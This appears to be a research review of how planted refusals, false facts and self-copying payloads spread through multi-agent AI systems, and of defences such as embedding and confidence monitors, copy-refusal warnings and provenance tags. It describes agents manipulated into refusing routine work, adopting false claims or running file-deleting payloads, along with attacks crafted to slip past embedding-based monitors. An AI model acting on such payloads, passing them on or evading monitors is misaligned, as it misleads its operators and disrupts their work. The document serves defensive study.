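An operator can use an isolated copy of the system to test whether refusals spread between agents. The operator plants a harmless document that makes one agent decline a routine question, deletes the document, and asks another agent the same question. If the second agent also declines, but answers normally in a fresh copy that never held the document, the refusal has spread from the first agent to the second.

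### Signs to monitor

The refusal rate, the obvious measure, needs a separate baseline for each type of task. Before any attack, the systems that Suo and colleagues tested failed to answer 43% of HotpotQA questions and 13% of questions in each of the other two collections. An average across all three would hide a sharp rise in one of them.

Even a separate baseline can miss an attack on a single question. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 200 supplier questions a week and normally declines 10 of them. If a planted document makes the agent decline one question that comes up four times a week, expected refusals rise to about 14, which is within ordinary weekly variation. Grouping the log by question makes the change much clearer, because the agent declined that question all four times.

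Recording which documents an agent read before it declined also helps. If most refusals on a topic come after agents read the same document, the operator can rerun those tasks without it. If an agent then answers, the document probably caused its refusal. Removing the suspect document is a better test than adding good ones, because TabooRAG often worked even when the correct answer was in the model's context. The rerun cannot show whether the document is false, because a genuine confidentiality notice would have the same effect. Someone still has to check the notice with its supposed issuer.

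The firm can check for soft failures by regularly asking routine questions with known answers and scoring whether each reply commits to the right fact. The questions should be the ones that matter most to the business, because blocker documents never surfaced for unrelated questions and a general quality test could easily miss them. The same judge model should score the replies each time. When Zhang and colleagues gave answers from one setup to four judges, the soft-failure rate ranged from 81 to 91%, so a change of judge could look like a change in the system.

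### Whether declining is the safe failure

Some operators may accept these failures, reasoning that an agent that declines at least does nothing wrong. That reasoning is sound for many tasks. For example, a person can often supply a missing price within the hour, while an order based on a false price may be hard to undo.

The comparison can be made explicit. Let q be the chance that the agent's answer would be wrong, W the harm from a wrong answer and D the harm from delay. Declining is better only when

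q × W > D

If q is 10%, a wrong answer must do more than ten times the harm of a delay before declining is the better choice.

Suppose a manufacturer warns the firm that one batch of batteries can catch fire, and a manager asks the purchasing agent which outgoing orders contain them. The agent declines because a planted document claims that batch records are confidential. A list missing one order would have let one dangerous shipment leave, but without a list they may all leave. Delay here does at least as much harm as a wrong answer, so declining is worse than answering, even if the agent is often wrong. The planted document makes disclosure look more harmful than it is.

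The length of the delay depends on who receives the refusal. A manager who sees it at once can look up the orders by hand. If it goes to the scheduling agent, that agent may record the task as closed, and no person may learn of the refusal. Urgent tasks therefore need a deadline and a named person who receives any refusal and the document that prompted it.

Telling agents to be more careful does not reliably help. When Li and colleagues switched to a more safety-focused prompt, TabooRAG's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 62 to 81% on Llama-3-8B and from 64 to 75% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but fell from 65 to 56% on Qwen3-32B.

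## False facts as the payload

Unlike a planted refusal, which stops agents from working, a planted false fact lets them carry on but makes their work wrong. Like the supplier claim, it needs no instructions to spread, because agents pass on whatever looks useful for their work.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested three open models as single agents. They asked each model questions on common sense, moral judgment and general knowledge, with a short passage attached as extra information. False passages relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant passages and empty filler usually changed it by no more than 6 points. The false passages were written in eight styles, including hoax, rumour and propaganda, but the style made little difference. A filter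 for sensational writing would therefore miss plainly written false passages, which mislead models about as much.

Supporting evidence matters more than style. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models about simple facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Vicuna 7B, a small open model, gave the chosen false answer 1.5% of the time unprompted, 47.7% when the prompt asserted it, and 87.1% when the prompt also included evidence the model itself had invented. Gemma 7B accepted 96% of bare assertions, so evidence could add little. An agent that has accepted a false claim can therefore write the evidence that convinces the next agent.

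### One altered agent among five

The main experiment by Ju and colleagues dates from July 2024 and used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so its rates don't estimate those of current systems. It assumed that an attacker supplies one agent to a shared platform and can change that agent's internal parameters but not any prompts. The altered agent held a false fact the attacker had chosen and tended to argue for it with detailed evidence. It joined four unaltered agents in a group chat, where all five discussed the topic for three rounds.

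The researchers used ordinary false facts and toxic ones. For a man who died of tuberculosis, for example, the ordinary version gave stomach cancer as the cause of death and the toxic version gave a drug overdose. The table shows how often agents gave the false answer after the chat, for facts from the CounterFact collection.

| Model | Ordinary: unaltered agents | Ordinary: altered agent | Toxic: unaltered agents | Toxic: altered agent |
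|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42.3% | 62.7% | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.4% | 79.5% | 15.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 50.9% | 61.7% | 18.0% | 24.5% |

With Vicuna, the share of unaltered agents that adopted an ordinary false fact fell to 28.8% in groups of ten. Ju and colleagues conclude that smaller communities are more vulnerable. For an operator who cares about the reproduction number, the count matters more than the share, and the count rose: about 1.7 of four unaltered agents in the smaller group, and about 2.6 of nine in the larger one. (Neither figure is a pure R, because agents in a group chat also persuade one another.)

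The false facts can outlast the chat because some agents store old conversations and search them when answering later questions. To test this, the researchers built a store of 1,000 conversations, only one of which concerned the fact in question, and gave unaltered models the ten most similar excerpts. The models gave the ordinary false answer to 40.5% (Vicuna), 40.4% (LLaMA 3) and 50.7% (Gemma) of CounterFact questions, about as often as in the chat. Toxic answers persisted in 3.8 to 20.8% of cases. Removing the altered agent after the chat would not have changed these results, which is one reason to keep new claims out of memory until they pass a check.

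### Whether safety training explains the gap

Ju and colleagues attribute the weaker spread of toxic facts to the models' safety training. If they are right, the training protects agents against toxic false facts but leaves them open to non-toxic ones. This would also fit the finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues that harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones, but the data only partly support Ju and colleagues' explanation.

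The altered agents themselves repeated the toxic claims less often than ordinary facts. After the chat, Vicuna's altered agent gave the toxic answer 24.7% of the time, against 62.7% for ordinary facts, and an agent that has dropped a claim is unlikely to spread it. Dividing the unaltered agents' rate by the altered agent's rate gives a rough measure of how well a claim passed between them. For Vicuna, this ratio falls only from 0.67 for ordinary facts to 0.62 for toxic ones. It falls from 0.48 to 0.41 for LLaMA 3 and from 0.82 to 0.73 for Gemma. On zsRE, the other collection of facts, LLaMA 3's ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.66. Much of the gap in spread between toxic and ordinary facts therefore seems to come from the altered agents repeating the toxic ones less often.

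For LLaMA 3 and Gemma, part of the reason is that the alteration was less effective. Tested alone, their altered agents gave the toxic answer only 45% and 50% of the time. Vicuna is harder to explain, because its altered agent gave the toxic answer 97% of the time alone but 25% after the chat. Perhaps the other agents persuaded it to drop the claim. If so, their resistance also lowered the altered agent's rate, and the ratio understates the effect of safety training.

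The single-agent test avoids this problem because it has no altered agent. On CounterFact, with evidence each model had written itself, Vicuna accepted 68.7% of toxic claims and 87.1% of ordinary ones, and LLaMA 3 accepted 72.7% and 90.6%. Gemma accepted both at nearly the same rate (95.2% and 96.7%), although it did distinguish them on zsRE. The models do resist toxic claims, but on CounterFact this lowered acceptance by about a fifth at most, whereas in the group chats adoption of toxic claims was 60 to 65% lower than that of ordinary ones.

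Plausibility could also account for some of the difference. GPT-4 wrote the toxic answers, and they don't always fit the question. One gives a baseball player's sport as "beggar", which even a model with no safety training might reject as nonsense. A fairer test would match the two sets for plausibility and include a model with no safety training. Whatever the cause, the ordinary false facts reached 38 to 51% of unaltered agents on CounterFact, and they contain nothing that a harm filter is designed to block.

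### One false witness among current models

Newer models are also vulnerable. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested groups of five agents built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Each agent saw part of a story in which an object is moved several times, and the group had to work out where it ended up. Two agents saw the last move. In one condition both reported it honestly, and in the other one lied.

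When every agent was honest, at least three of the four agents other than the potential liar chose the right place in 72.5% of 360 runs. With one liar, the figure was 14.2%. About half of the failures ended with a majority choosing the false place, and the rest ended without agreement. Grok-4.5 did best when every agent was honest and worst when one lied, so a good score on ordinary teamwork is a poor guide to this risk.

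The discussion included the true account as well as the false one. The three agents who had not seen the last move mentioned both witnesses about equally often, but endorsed the liar's account in 70.7% of their statements and the honest account in 25.4%. They may have favoured the false account because it explained away the true one, for instance by adding a later move.

Yan and colleagues then had the liar testify once and leave before the discussion. With GPT-5.5, the remaining agents reached the right answer in 93 of 120 runs if the liar left without testifying and in 37 if it left after a false statement, so most of the damage came from that one statement.

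A liar has an advantage in these stories, because agents could not look anything up and ran with little or no extended reasoning. The supplier email has a similar advantage, though, because no other agent in the firm knows the component maker's plans.

### Finding deviant agents by their embeddings

One group of defences uses embeddings to detect agents whose messages stand out. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings therefore measures how much two messages differ. The defence computes an embedding for every message, adjusts it for what neighbouring agents are writing, and scores how abnormal the result is. If the score passes a limit, the defence blocks the message or cuts off the agent.

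Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, argue that embedding-based defences had done well because the test attackers were easy to spot, writing long, insistent messages while honest agents exchanged short, factual ones. The researchers built three near-benign attacks, which either kept the attacker's messages close to ordinary ones or pushed honest agents into disagreement, so that ordinary messages were more spread out in embedding space.

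A short proof shows why a gap must exist. Suppose that every honest message scores at least γ, that the software passes any score of 0 or more, and that moving a message by one unit of distance changes its score by at most L. A message at distance d from the nearest honest one then scores at least γ − L × d, so it passes whenever

d ≤ γ / L

If γ is 2 and L is 10, the defence passes everything within 0.2 of an honest message. Training against obvious attackers can make γ large, which widens this range. The proof does not establish how wide the range is in a real detector, but the measured distances suggest that it matters. Obvious attackers were on average 0.236 from honest messages. In one near-benign attack the distance was 0.156, while honest agents that disagreed were 0.162 apart, so a limit strict enough to exclude that attacker would also exclude honest agents that disagree.

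The next table shows how well each signal separated attackers from honest agents over three rounds. The scores appear to use the same scale as elsewhere in the paper, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest agent. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Signal and attack | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
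| Embedding, obvious attack | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Embedding, near-benign attacks | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Confidence, near-benign attacks | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Confidence, near-benign attacks, with blocking | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Signals fade because honest agents start to repeat what the attacker wrote, and everyone's messages grow alike.

Zhang, Zheng and Chen propose using the confidence signal as a defence. Like perplexity, it is calculated from token probabilities, but it uses those of the model that wrote the message. A wide spread over the possible next tokens means that the model was unsure. The defence scores each message by averaging the confidence of its most uncertain tokens. It then either withholds low-confidence messages or attaches the scores and tells receiving agents to discount messages that score low. On exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 65.0% without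 an attack and 38.8% under the near-benign attacks. Of the embedding defences, G-Safeguard barely helped, at 39.3%, and GUARDIAN lowered accuracy further, to 32.6%. The confidence defence raised it to 52.7%. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised accuracy under attack from 64.5% to 71.9%.

The attack also did better in densely linked networks. It steered the final answer in 48% of cases when every agent could read every other agent, and in 16% when only a tenth of the possible links existed. Together, the two results favour intervening in the first round and limiting the links between agents.

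Confidence probably wouldn't expose the supplier claim. The attackers in these tests argued for wrong answers to questions that the model could often answer correctly, which may have made their wording less certain. The mail agent only reports what it has read, so it has no reason to be unsure. The three attacks were also designed to beat embeddings, so they don't show how the confidence defence would perform against an adaptive attack, one redesigned with knowledge of that defence. The defence also needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't give operators.

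### Independent answers before discussion

Checking whether a claim is true requires something the claim has not already influenced. The simplest option is an agent that hasn't read it. Becker and colleagues compared a debate among three agents with a majority vote over three separate answers from the same model. They gave the false passage to the same number of agents in both setups.

When one of the three agents had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions, debates that ended in a vote did 7 to 12 points worse than the vote alone for all three models. The misinformed agent could persuade its peers in a debate, but they outnumbered it in the vote. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for separate answers.

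Honest agents that disagreed with a misinformed agent adopted its answer no more often than they adopted that of any other dissenting peer. Misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed more often and because of when they spoke. They won over a peer in 24 to 62% of cases when they spoke last in the round, and in at most 17% when they spoke first. Fixing the speaking order is not a reliable defence, however, since Ju and colleagues found that false facts spread less when the altered agent always spoke last than when the order was random.

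Voting on separate answers loses its advantage over debate once most of the agents have read the false passage. When two or all three agents had read it, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points, or up to 29 if the last speaker's answer was taken as the group's. When all three had read it, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen it.

The usefulness of asking several agents therefore depends on timing. If the six-agent firm asks three agents whether the component is going out of production before the summary reaches the document store, at most one of them has the email. A day later, all three may have read the summary, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the claim is true.

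### Fact-checking agents

An operator can instead assign an agent to check what the others write. Becker and colleagues tried a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2 to 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points for two of the models. They suggest the verifier came too late, after the agents had stated their solutions.

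A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable did better. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. However, the warning works by casting doubt on a labelled piece of outside text. The firm's reporting agent finds the supplier claim in an internal document, so the warning would not cover it unless the claim came with a record of its source.

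Checks are more effective when made earlier. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, built ARGUS, which places a correcting agent on the busiest and most central message channels. The agent reads each message, compares doubtful statements with the information in its own model, and rewrites those that conflict. They tested ARGUS on 108 tasks with false arguments planted in prompts, tools or a shared database.

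| Model | Tasks completed under attack | With self-checking | With ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 82.6% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 69.5% | 72.4% |

Asking agents to check themselves helped little, while a separate corrector recovered 4 to 11 points. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and a GPT-4o judge scored the results.

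ARGUS defines misinformation as content that contradicts what the model already knows, which the supplier claim does not do. The paper acknowledges that recent outside facts would need other defences and that the corrector adds computation. Better knowledge alone might not be enough either. The researchers scored outputs from 0 to 10 for how far they served the false claim. With planted prompts, the score was 4.9 with no defence and 3.5 with ARGUS. Giving the corrector the right answer lowered it only to 3.3, well above the 1.3 measured without an attack. Most of the remaining effect must come from messages that the corrector did not intercept or agents that it failed to convince.

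Checkers without evidence of their own can still make a group more careful. Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the story. When the observers took part in the discussion, majorities for the false place fell by 90%, but majorities for the right place also fell. Losing some correct majorities to avoid false ones makes sense for a purchase that would be hard to reverse, but not for an urgent safety question.

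### When checkers share a model or a source

Using several checkers instead of one helps only if they make mistakes on different claims, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, so upgrading every checker may make them less independent.

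In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If n forecasters make errors of equal size with correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people at 0.2 about 2.1.

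Voting among models can be less accurate than relying on one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their writing compressed together, a sign of shared patterns. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. It was almost the same whether the models' answers were close or far apart in meaning (0.141 and 0.139). An operator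 choosing a second checker should therefore compare the two models' mistakes on the firm's own questions, rather than assume that answers that read differently reflect independent judgement.

Unrelated models can agree on a false claim if they all rely on the same document. This is why the second model in the TabooRAG tests approved nearly all the refusals. The firm has the same problem whenever an agent confirms the supplier claim by searching the document store, because the search returns the mail agent's summary of the email.

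Looking the claim up elsewhere avoids that loop. *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes an agent that searches the web, rates the credibility of each source, checks numbers and logs its evidence. Only this kind of check could settle the supplier claim, since the answer lies outside the firm. But *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, warns that attackers can manipulate the searches and databases these agents depend on. It cites Fact2Fiction, an attack that plants false evidence tailored to how a checker breaks a claim into parts.

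The agent should check the supplier claim with the component maker, through a contact the firm had before the email arrived, and ignore any link or telephone number in the email. Two web pages that repeat the same announcement count as one source. Checking every statement this way would be slow, so the firm could do it only for claims that would change an order, a payment or a safety decision.

The firm can measure what its checker adds by planting a harmless false claim in an isolated copy of the system and running the check three times. In the first run, the checker can read only the document store. In the second, it can also reach a truthful outside source, and in the third, that source repeats the false claim. If the checker rejects the claim only in the second run, it depends entirely on the source it consults. If it accepts the claim in all three, the lookup adds work but no protection.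 Repeating the runs with a true claim shows how often the checker blocks legitimate news.

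## Teaching agents to refuse to pass instructions on

Agents can still stop a payload that contains nothing harmful by refusing to copy it. A payload that relies on instructions to spread does so only if each agent passes it on, so if agents refuse, it stops at the first agent. They don't have to judge whether the rest of the message is harmful.

The main evidence for this approach is the August 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the other two were on the company's fellowship programme. Their affiliations matter because a Claude model resisted the payloads best. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments.

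### Coding teams and chains of pairs

In the coding experiments, five agents took tasks from a shared queue, and a sixth carried the payload in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any message. In one layout, the sixth agent could message the other five agents directly. In the second, it could message only one of them, so the payload needed two hops to reach the rest.

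After their 30 turns, the five colleagues learned that their context was about to be erased and had one last turn to save notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. In the whale campaign, an agent that merely retold a whale story scored 1, while a 3 required independent advocacy, such as proposing new conservation measures. This standard suits beliefs but would undercount the spread of a false fact, because an agent can spread one just by repeating it.

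The chain experiments followed payloads over more hops. Each agent had its own isolated computer with a memory file and an identity file. The software loaded the identity file, which the agent could rewrite, into the agent's system prompt. The researchers put a payload in the first agent's identity file and ran several separate sessions in which that agent and a fresh one took ten turns each. They then erased the conversations, kept the files, and paired the newly infected agents with more fresh ones.

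Some payloads in the chain were meant to instil a belief, which the researchers tested for by asking agents indirect questions. Four others were meant to trigger an action, ranging from creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. For these four, a judge model counted an agent as infected if its files contained the payload's content and would probably make the agent spread it again. The researchers found versions of all four that spread among agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth action payload, meant to leak secrets, had some success on Gemini 3 Flash but never spread on Haiku.

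### Harmful beliefs and ordinary-looking actions

Harmful beliefs spread less well than benign ones, but the size of the gap depended on the model. In the coding team, a belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, while those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Haiku resisted it. No harmful belief spread down a chain of Haiku agents either. Existing safety training therefore probably gives some protection when the payload is openly harmful.

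That protection did not extend to the action payloads. GPT-5.4 resisted the AI supremacy payload in the coding team, but in the chain it was about as susceptible to action payloads as Haiku. An operator who tests a model only with extreme beliefs could therefore judge it safe when it would still pass on an instruction that looks like routine maintenance.

### The identity file

Whether an action payload spread again depended strongly on where the agent saved it. The next table shows the outcomes of attempts to pass a payload to a fresh agent. After the first hop, 88% of these attempts came from agents carrying the payload in their identity file and 12% from agents carrying it in other files.

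| Agent carrying the payload | New agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent failed to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, set up by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, in its identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from carriers that never passed the payload on. When a carrier did pass it on, the new agent became infected in about 71% of cases (55 of 77) if the payload was in the carrier's identity file, and in about 55% (17 of 31) if it was elsewhere. After an agent lost its context, it saw its identity file automatically but often overlooked or dismissed instructions in other files.

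In the simple model of spread, a payload with a 55% chance of transmission grows if each affected agent has about two meetings, while one with a 17% chance needs about six. An agent in the six-agent firm has only five colleagues, so at 17% R would be at most 0.85. However, the researchers did not assign payloads to files at random. Agents that saved the text elsewhere may have been less persuaded by it, so moving a payload out of the identity file might not lower its chance of transmission to 17%. The result is still a good reason to stop agents from rewriting their own identity files.

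### Models that refuse to copy

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads. Even the first agent, which had the payload in its own identity file, rejected it, deleted the text and warned its partner. The researchers tried and failed to develop new payloads that worked against Sonnet, including ones with harmless actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, and one of its agents said it would not take part in self-replication even if the content was benign. Gemini's resistance weakened when the agent's identity file was empty.

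Both models treated the act of copying as the problem, which is what an operator wants. GPT-5.4 did not, so general ability does not guarantee this behaviour. The operator has to test the exact model and system prompt in use, and test again after changing either.

Agents with an empty identity file were easier to infect, while agents with coding tasks spread payloads less. This was mainly because infected agents were occupied with project files and didn't contact anyone, not because they refused to pass the payload on. The payload may still be in their files, and they could spread it when they have less work.

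### The warning paragraph

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a short paragraph to the default identity file, warning agents that some others carried self-spreading ideas or goals and asking them to help stop the spread. It also included a rule for recognising such messages: if someone asked an agent to do something and to pass the request to the next agent, it should not comply. A model wrote the paragraph in one attempt, and the researchers did not refine it.

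With the warning in place, the action payloads stopped spreading. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the payload from its identity file.

The researchers think a warning against copying works because their payloads needed explicit copying instructions to spread. If an attacker weakens those instructions, agents stop passing the payload on, but if the attacker keeps them, a warned agent can recognise the payload. A harm filter is easier to evade because it depends on wording that the attacker can replace.

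They tested this by redesigning the action payloads against the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 rounds and more than 150 variants, no payload got beyond one hop. Most failed to convince even the first agent they reached. In rare cases an agent performed the action but refused to pass the request on. One variant of the cryptocurrency advertisement made a single hop about 5% of the time. At that rate, each affected agent would need more than 20 meetings for the spread to keep growing.

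This is better evidence than a test with fixed payloads, because the model revising them had access to the failed conversations, which showed what it had to overcome. The attacking model was still limited, because the researchers gave it no proven jailbreak methods. They acknowledge that a jailbreak might make an agent ignore its system prompt. They also tested the redesigned payloads on only one model. Payloads can change without an attacker too. In separate runs of 20 hops without the warning, agents altered the text as they passed it along, and some altered versions of two payloads spread better than the originals.

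An operator should put the warning in a part of the system prompt that agents cannot edit. In the experiments, the warning was in a file that agents could edit, so a persuasive message could in principle have led an agent to delete it.

Some agents may be outside the operator's control, such as those a supplier runs. If a share v of an agent's contacts always refuse, then

R = k × p × (1 − v)

With five contacts and a 55% chance of transmission to each, R is 2.75 without warnings. If three of the five refuse, R falls to 1.1, which can still be enough to sustain early spread. If four refuse, it falls to 0.55, which may be tolerable.

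### Less complete protection in other tests

Earlier work found a smaller benefit from warnings. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction that would lead to an explosion. It compared general safety instructions with "vaccines", invented memories of having handled a malicious message safely. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns others.

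Without a defence, the laboratory avoided the explosion in 76.7% of runs. This rose to 83.3% with passive vaccines, 87.2% with passive instructions, 87.8% with active instructions and 90% with active vaccines. Each figure covers 180 runs across five OpenAI models, so active vaccines beat active instructions by only four runs. Results also differed widely between models. GPT-4o mini avoided the explosion in half its runs without a defence and did no better with passive vaccines, but avoided it in 86.1% of runs with active vaccines.

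These models date from 2024, and the payload was openly dangerous, so the figures are a poor estimate of how current models would handle a benign-looking request. They do show that a substantial risk can remain after a warning. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), six agents had system prompts telling them to reject unauthorised requests, but four still acted outside their assigned roles in response to at least one attack. The paper argues that the agents could not reliably tell injected instructions from legitimate ones because both arrived as text through the same channel.

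The warning in the chain experiments gave agents an easier task than judging the sender's authority. An agent can often tell from a message alone that it asks to be copied, but it needs other information to tell whether the sender had the right to ask.

### Failed spread on social networks

Direct messages between two agents with little else to do favour the attacker. To test a more crowded setting, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook and filled it with posts by six agents. A fresh agent then read the feed, where the newest post was the payload. If the agent saved the payload, the researchers erased the agent's context, let it write a post, and showed that post to another agent.

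They found posts that infected the first agent, but none whose reposts infected a second agent, even when the action was harmless and the identity files were empty. Agents were warier of posts than of direct messages, and their reposts mixed the payload with other topics until little of it remained.

The researchers had some success only when they stopped relying on agents to copy the text. They changed an install script so that running it overwrote the agent's identity file. This produced one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4, but it did not work on Haiku. The agent can refuse only when someone asks it to run the script, because after that the software does the copying.

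Their finding that nothing spread very successfully on the real Moltbook rests on a search of about 1.4 million posts published up to 18 March 2026, roughly half of which belonged to a single spam campaign. Keyword searches and a judge model narrowed the rest to about 2,000 apparent attempts at self-spreading content from some 400 accounts. In nearly every case, a few accounts wrote most of the related posts, and activity soon died down when those accounts stopped posting. One campaign asked agents to post in a particular forum and copy the invitation into later posts. Seven accounts that were probably automated produced most of its traffic. Some other agents joined in, but the researchers found no sign that any recruited another agent.

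A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, though people may have helped agents spread it. The search began with phrases such as requests to repost or to change an agent's instructions, so it would have missed a false fact that agents repeated as ordinary news.

### Payloads with no instruction to copy

The warning worked in the experiments because the agents had no other reason to pass the payload on. Agents in the six-agent firm do have a reason, because forwarding supplier news and filing replies, including refusals, is part of their normal work. An agent there could follow the warning exactly and still spread a false fact or a refusal.

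That conclusion follows from the wording of the warning, which Papadopoulos and colleagues tested on action payloads but not on false facts or refusals. They note that their method was unlikely to produce subtle payloads, and they cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which one agent shifted another's preferences without either agent noticing.

An operator could widen the warning and tell agents to doubt anything another agent reports. But this removes the clear rule that made the original warning effective. It could also make agents decline more legitimate tasks, as a more safety-focused prompt did for some models in the TabooRAG tests.

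False content needs a check against evidence. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) found that models in medical multi-agent systems that had followed an injected text usually rejected it when asked to judge it against the observations. Its defence adds this judgement as a separate step. Attacks designed to get round the defence reached their target in 19 to 52% of cases without it and 3 to 14% with it. An attacker who could try repeatedly and learn from the system's answers still succeeded in 27 to 35% of cases, down from 54 to 84%. The supplier claim would be harder to check this way, because the firm has no observations of the component maker's plans.

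The firm can test which kinds of payload its warning stops by running three harmless ones in an isolated copy of the system. The first instructs agents to leave a marker and pass the instruction on, the second is a false fact, and the third is a notice that makes an agent decline a routine question. The tester runs each with and without the warning and counts how many new agents the payload reaches. If the warning stops only the first, the firm still needs other controls for the second and third.

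If the marker instruction reaches none of 15 new agents, the 95% upper limit on its chance of transmission is still about 3/15, or 20%. At that rate, an agent with five contacts would pass it to one of them on average, which is the threshold for growth. If it reaches none of 30, the limit falls to about 10%.

### Wrongly refused hand-offs

Many legitimate messages also ask an agent to do something and pass the request on. If a manufacturer recalls a batch of batteries, a manager might tell the purchasing agent to hold all affected orders and to tell every other agent to do the same. The manager's message fits the warning's description of a self-spreading message, and an agent that refuses it could let dangerous shipments leave.

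Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report how often warned agents refused legitimate requests. One warned agent apologised in case it had mistaken a genuine systems test for an attack, which suggests that the two can be hard to tell apart.

Peigné and colleagues came closer to measuring the side effects of these defences. They gave agents six harmless but unusual instructions, with and without each defence, and found that the defences tended to make agents less cooperative. For some models, the safest agents were also the most suspicious. However, the test did not measure whether agents would still relay ordinary requests.

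In document retrieval, the combined defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of benign texts, mostly because they contained language that resembled instructions, as technical manuals do. If agents refused legitimate hand-offs at the same rate, and independently, a task with five hand-offs would have about a 25% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. The actual rate for a copying warning could be much lower or higher, so the firm should replay a sample of its own hand-offs with and without the warning. The sample should over-represent recalls, password changes and urgent corrections, because they are rare but have to reach everyone.

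Allowing exceptions by role would reduce this drawback. Under Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, an unhelpful response is not automatically safe. Claude should treat instructions inside emails, documents and tool results as information, not as commands. But when one Claude agent directs others, it counts as their operator or user, so they should normally follow its instructions. It should treat what they send back only as information.

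Under these rules, an agent could relay the battery recall when it comes from the agent in charge and question the same request when it comes from an outside email. But if a payload persuades the agent in charge, it reaches the others with that agent's authority. The exception also fails if any agent can claim to be in charge, so the software has to verify who sent each message.

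## Recording where each message came from

Agents that refuse to copy instructions will still pass on a false price, because a price is not an instruction. The firm can instead attach a provenance tag to each message or memory, recording who produced it and from what sources. The tag can be text that the model reads, a cryptographic signature, or a label that ordinary code carries through every step and enforces.

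Suppose a web page lists one supplier's component at £2 when the real price is £5. A research agent reads the page and writes a summary of suppliers' prices. A reporting agent condenses that summary into one line of a weekly brief, and a purchasing agent prepares an order from the brief. By then two agents have rewritten the claim, and neither needed to mention the web page to do its job well.

### Tags that the model reads

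In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied how an attack spread between agents and then proposed tagging messages. They hid hostile instructions in emails, PDFs and web pages, which they gave to chains of agents built on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The instructions made each agent drop its own task, carry out the attacker's and copy the instructions into its output. In most of the attacks, the last agent left out the copy, so the user saw only the result, such as a malicious link.

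Copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the message history, because attacks that did not copy themselves then struggled to get past the second agent. In a simulated town where agents talked in random pairs, the infection reached all 10 agents in about five turns, and all 20 in a larger town in about six. The infection died out after three turns unless the text also raised its own rating in the agents' memory search.

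The proposed defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name before each message so that the receiving agent can tell another agent's output from a user's request. Used alone, it lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Marking, which adds a special symbol to agents' text, let through 76% of attacks when used alone and none when combined with tagging. Tagging combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request let through 3%.

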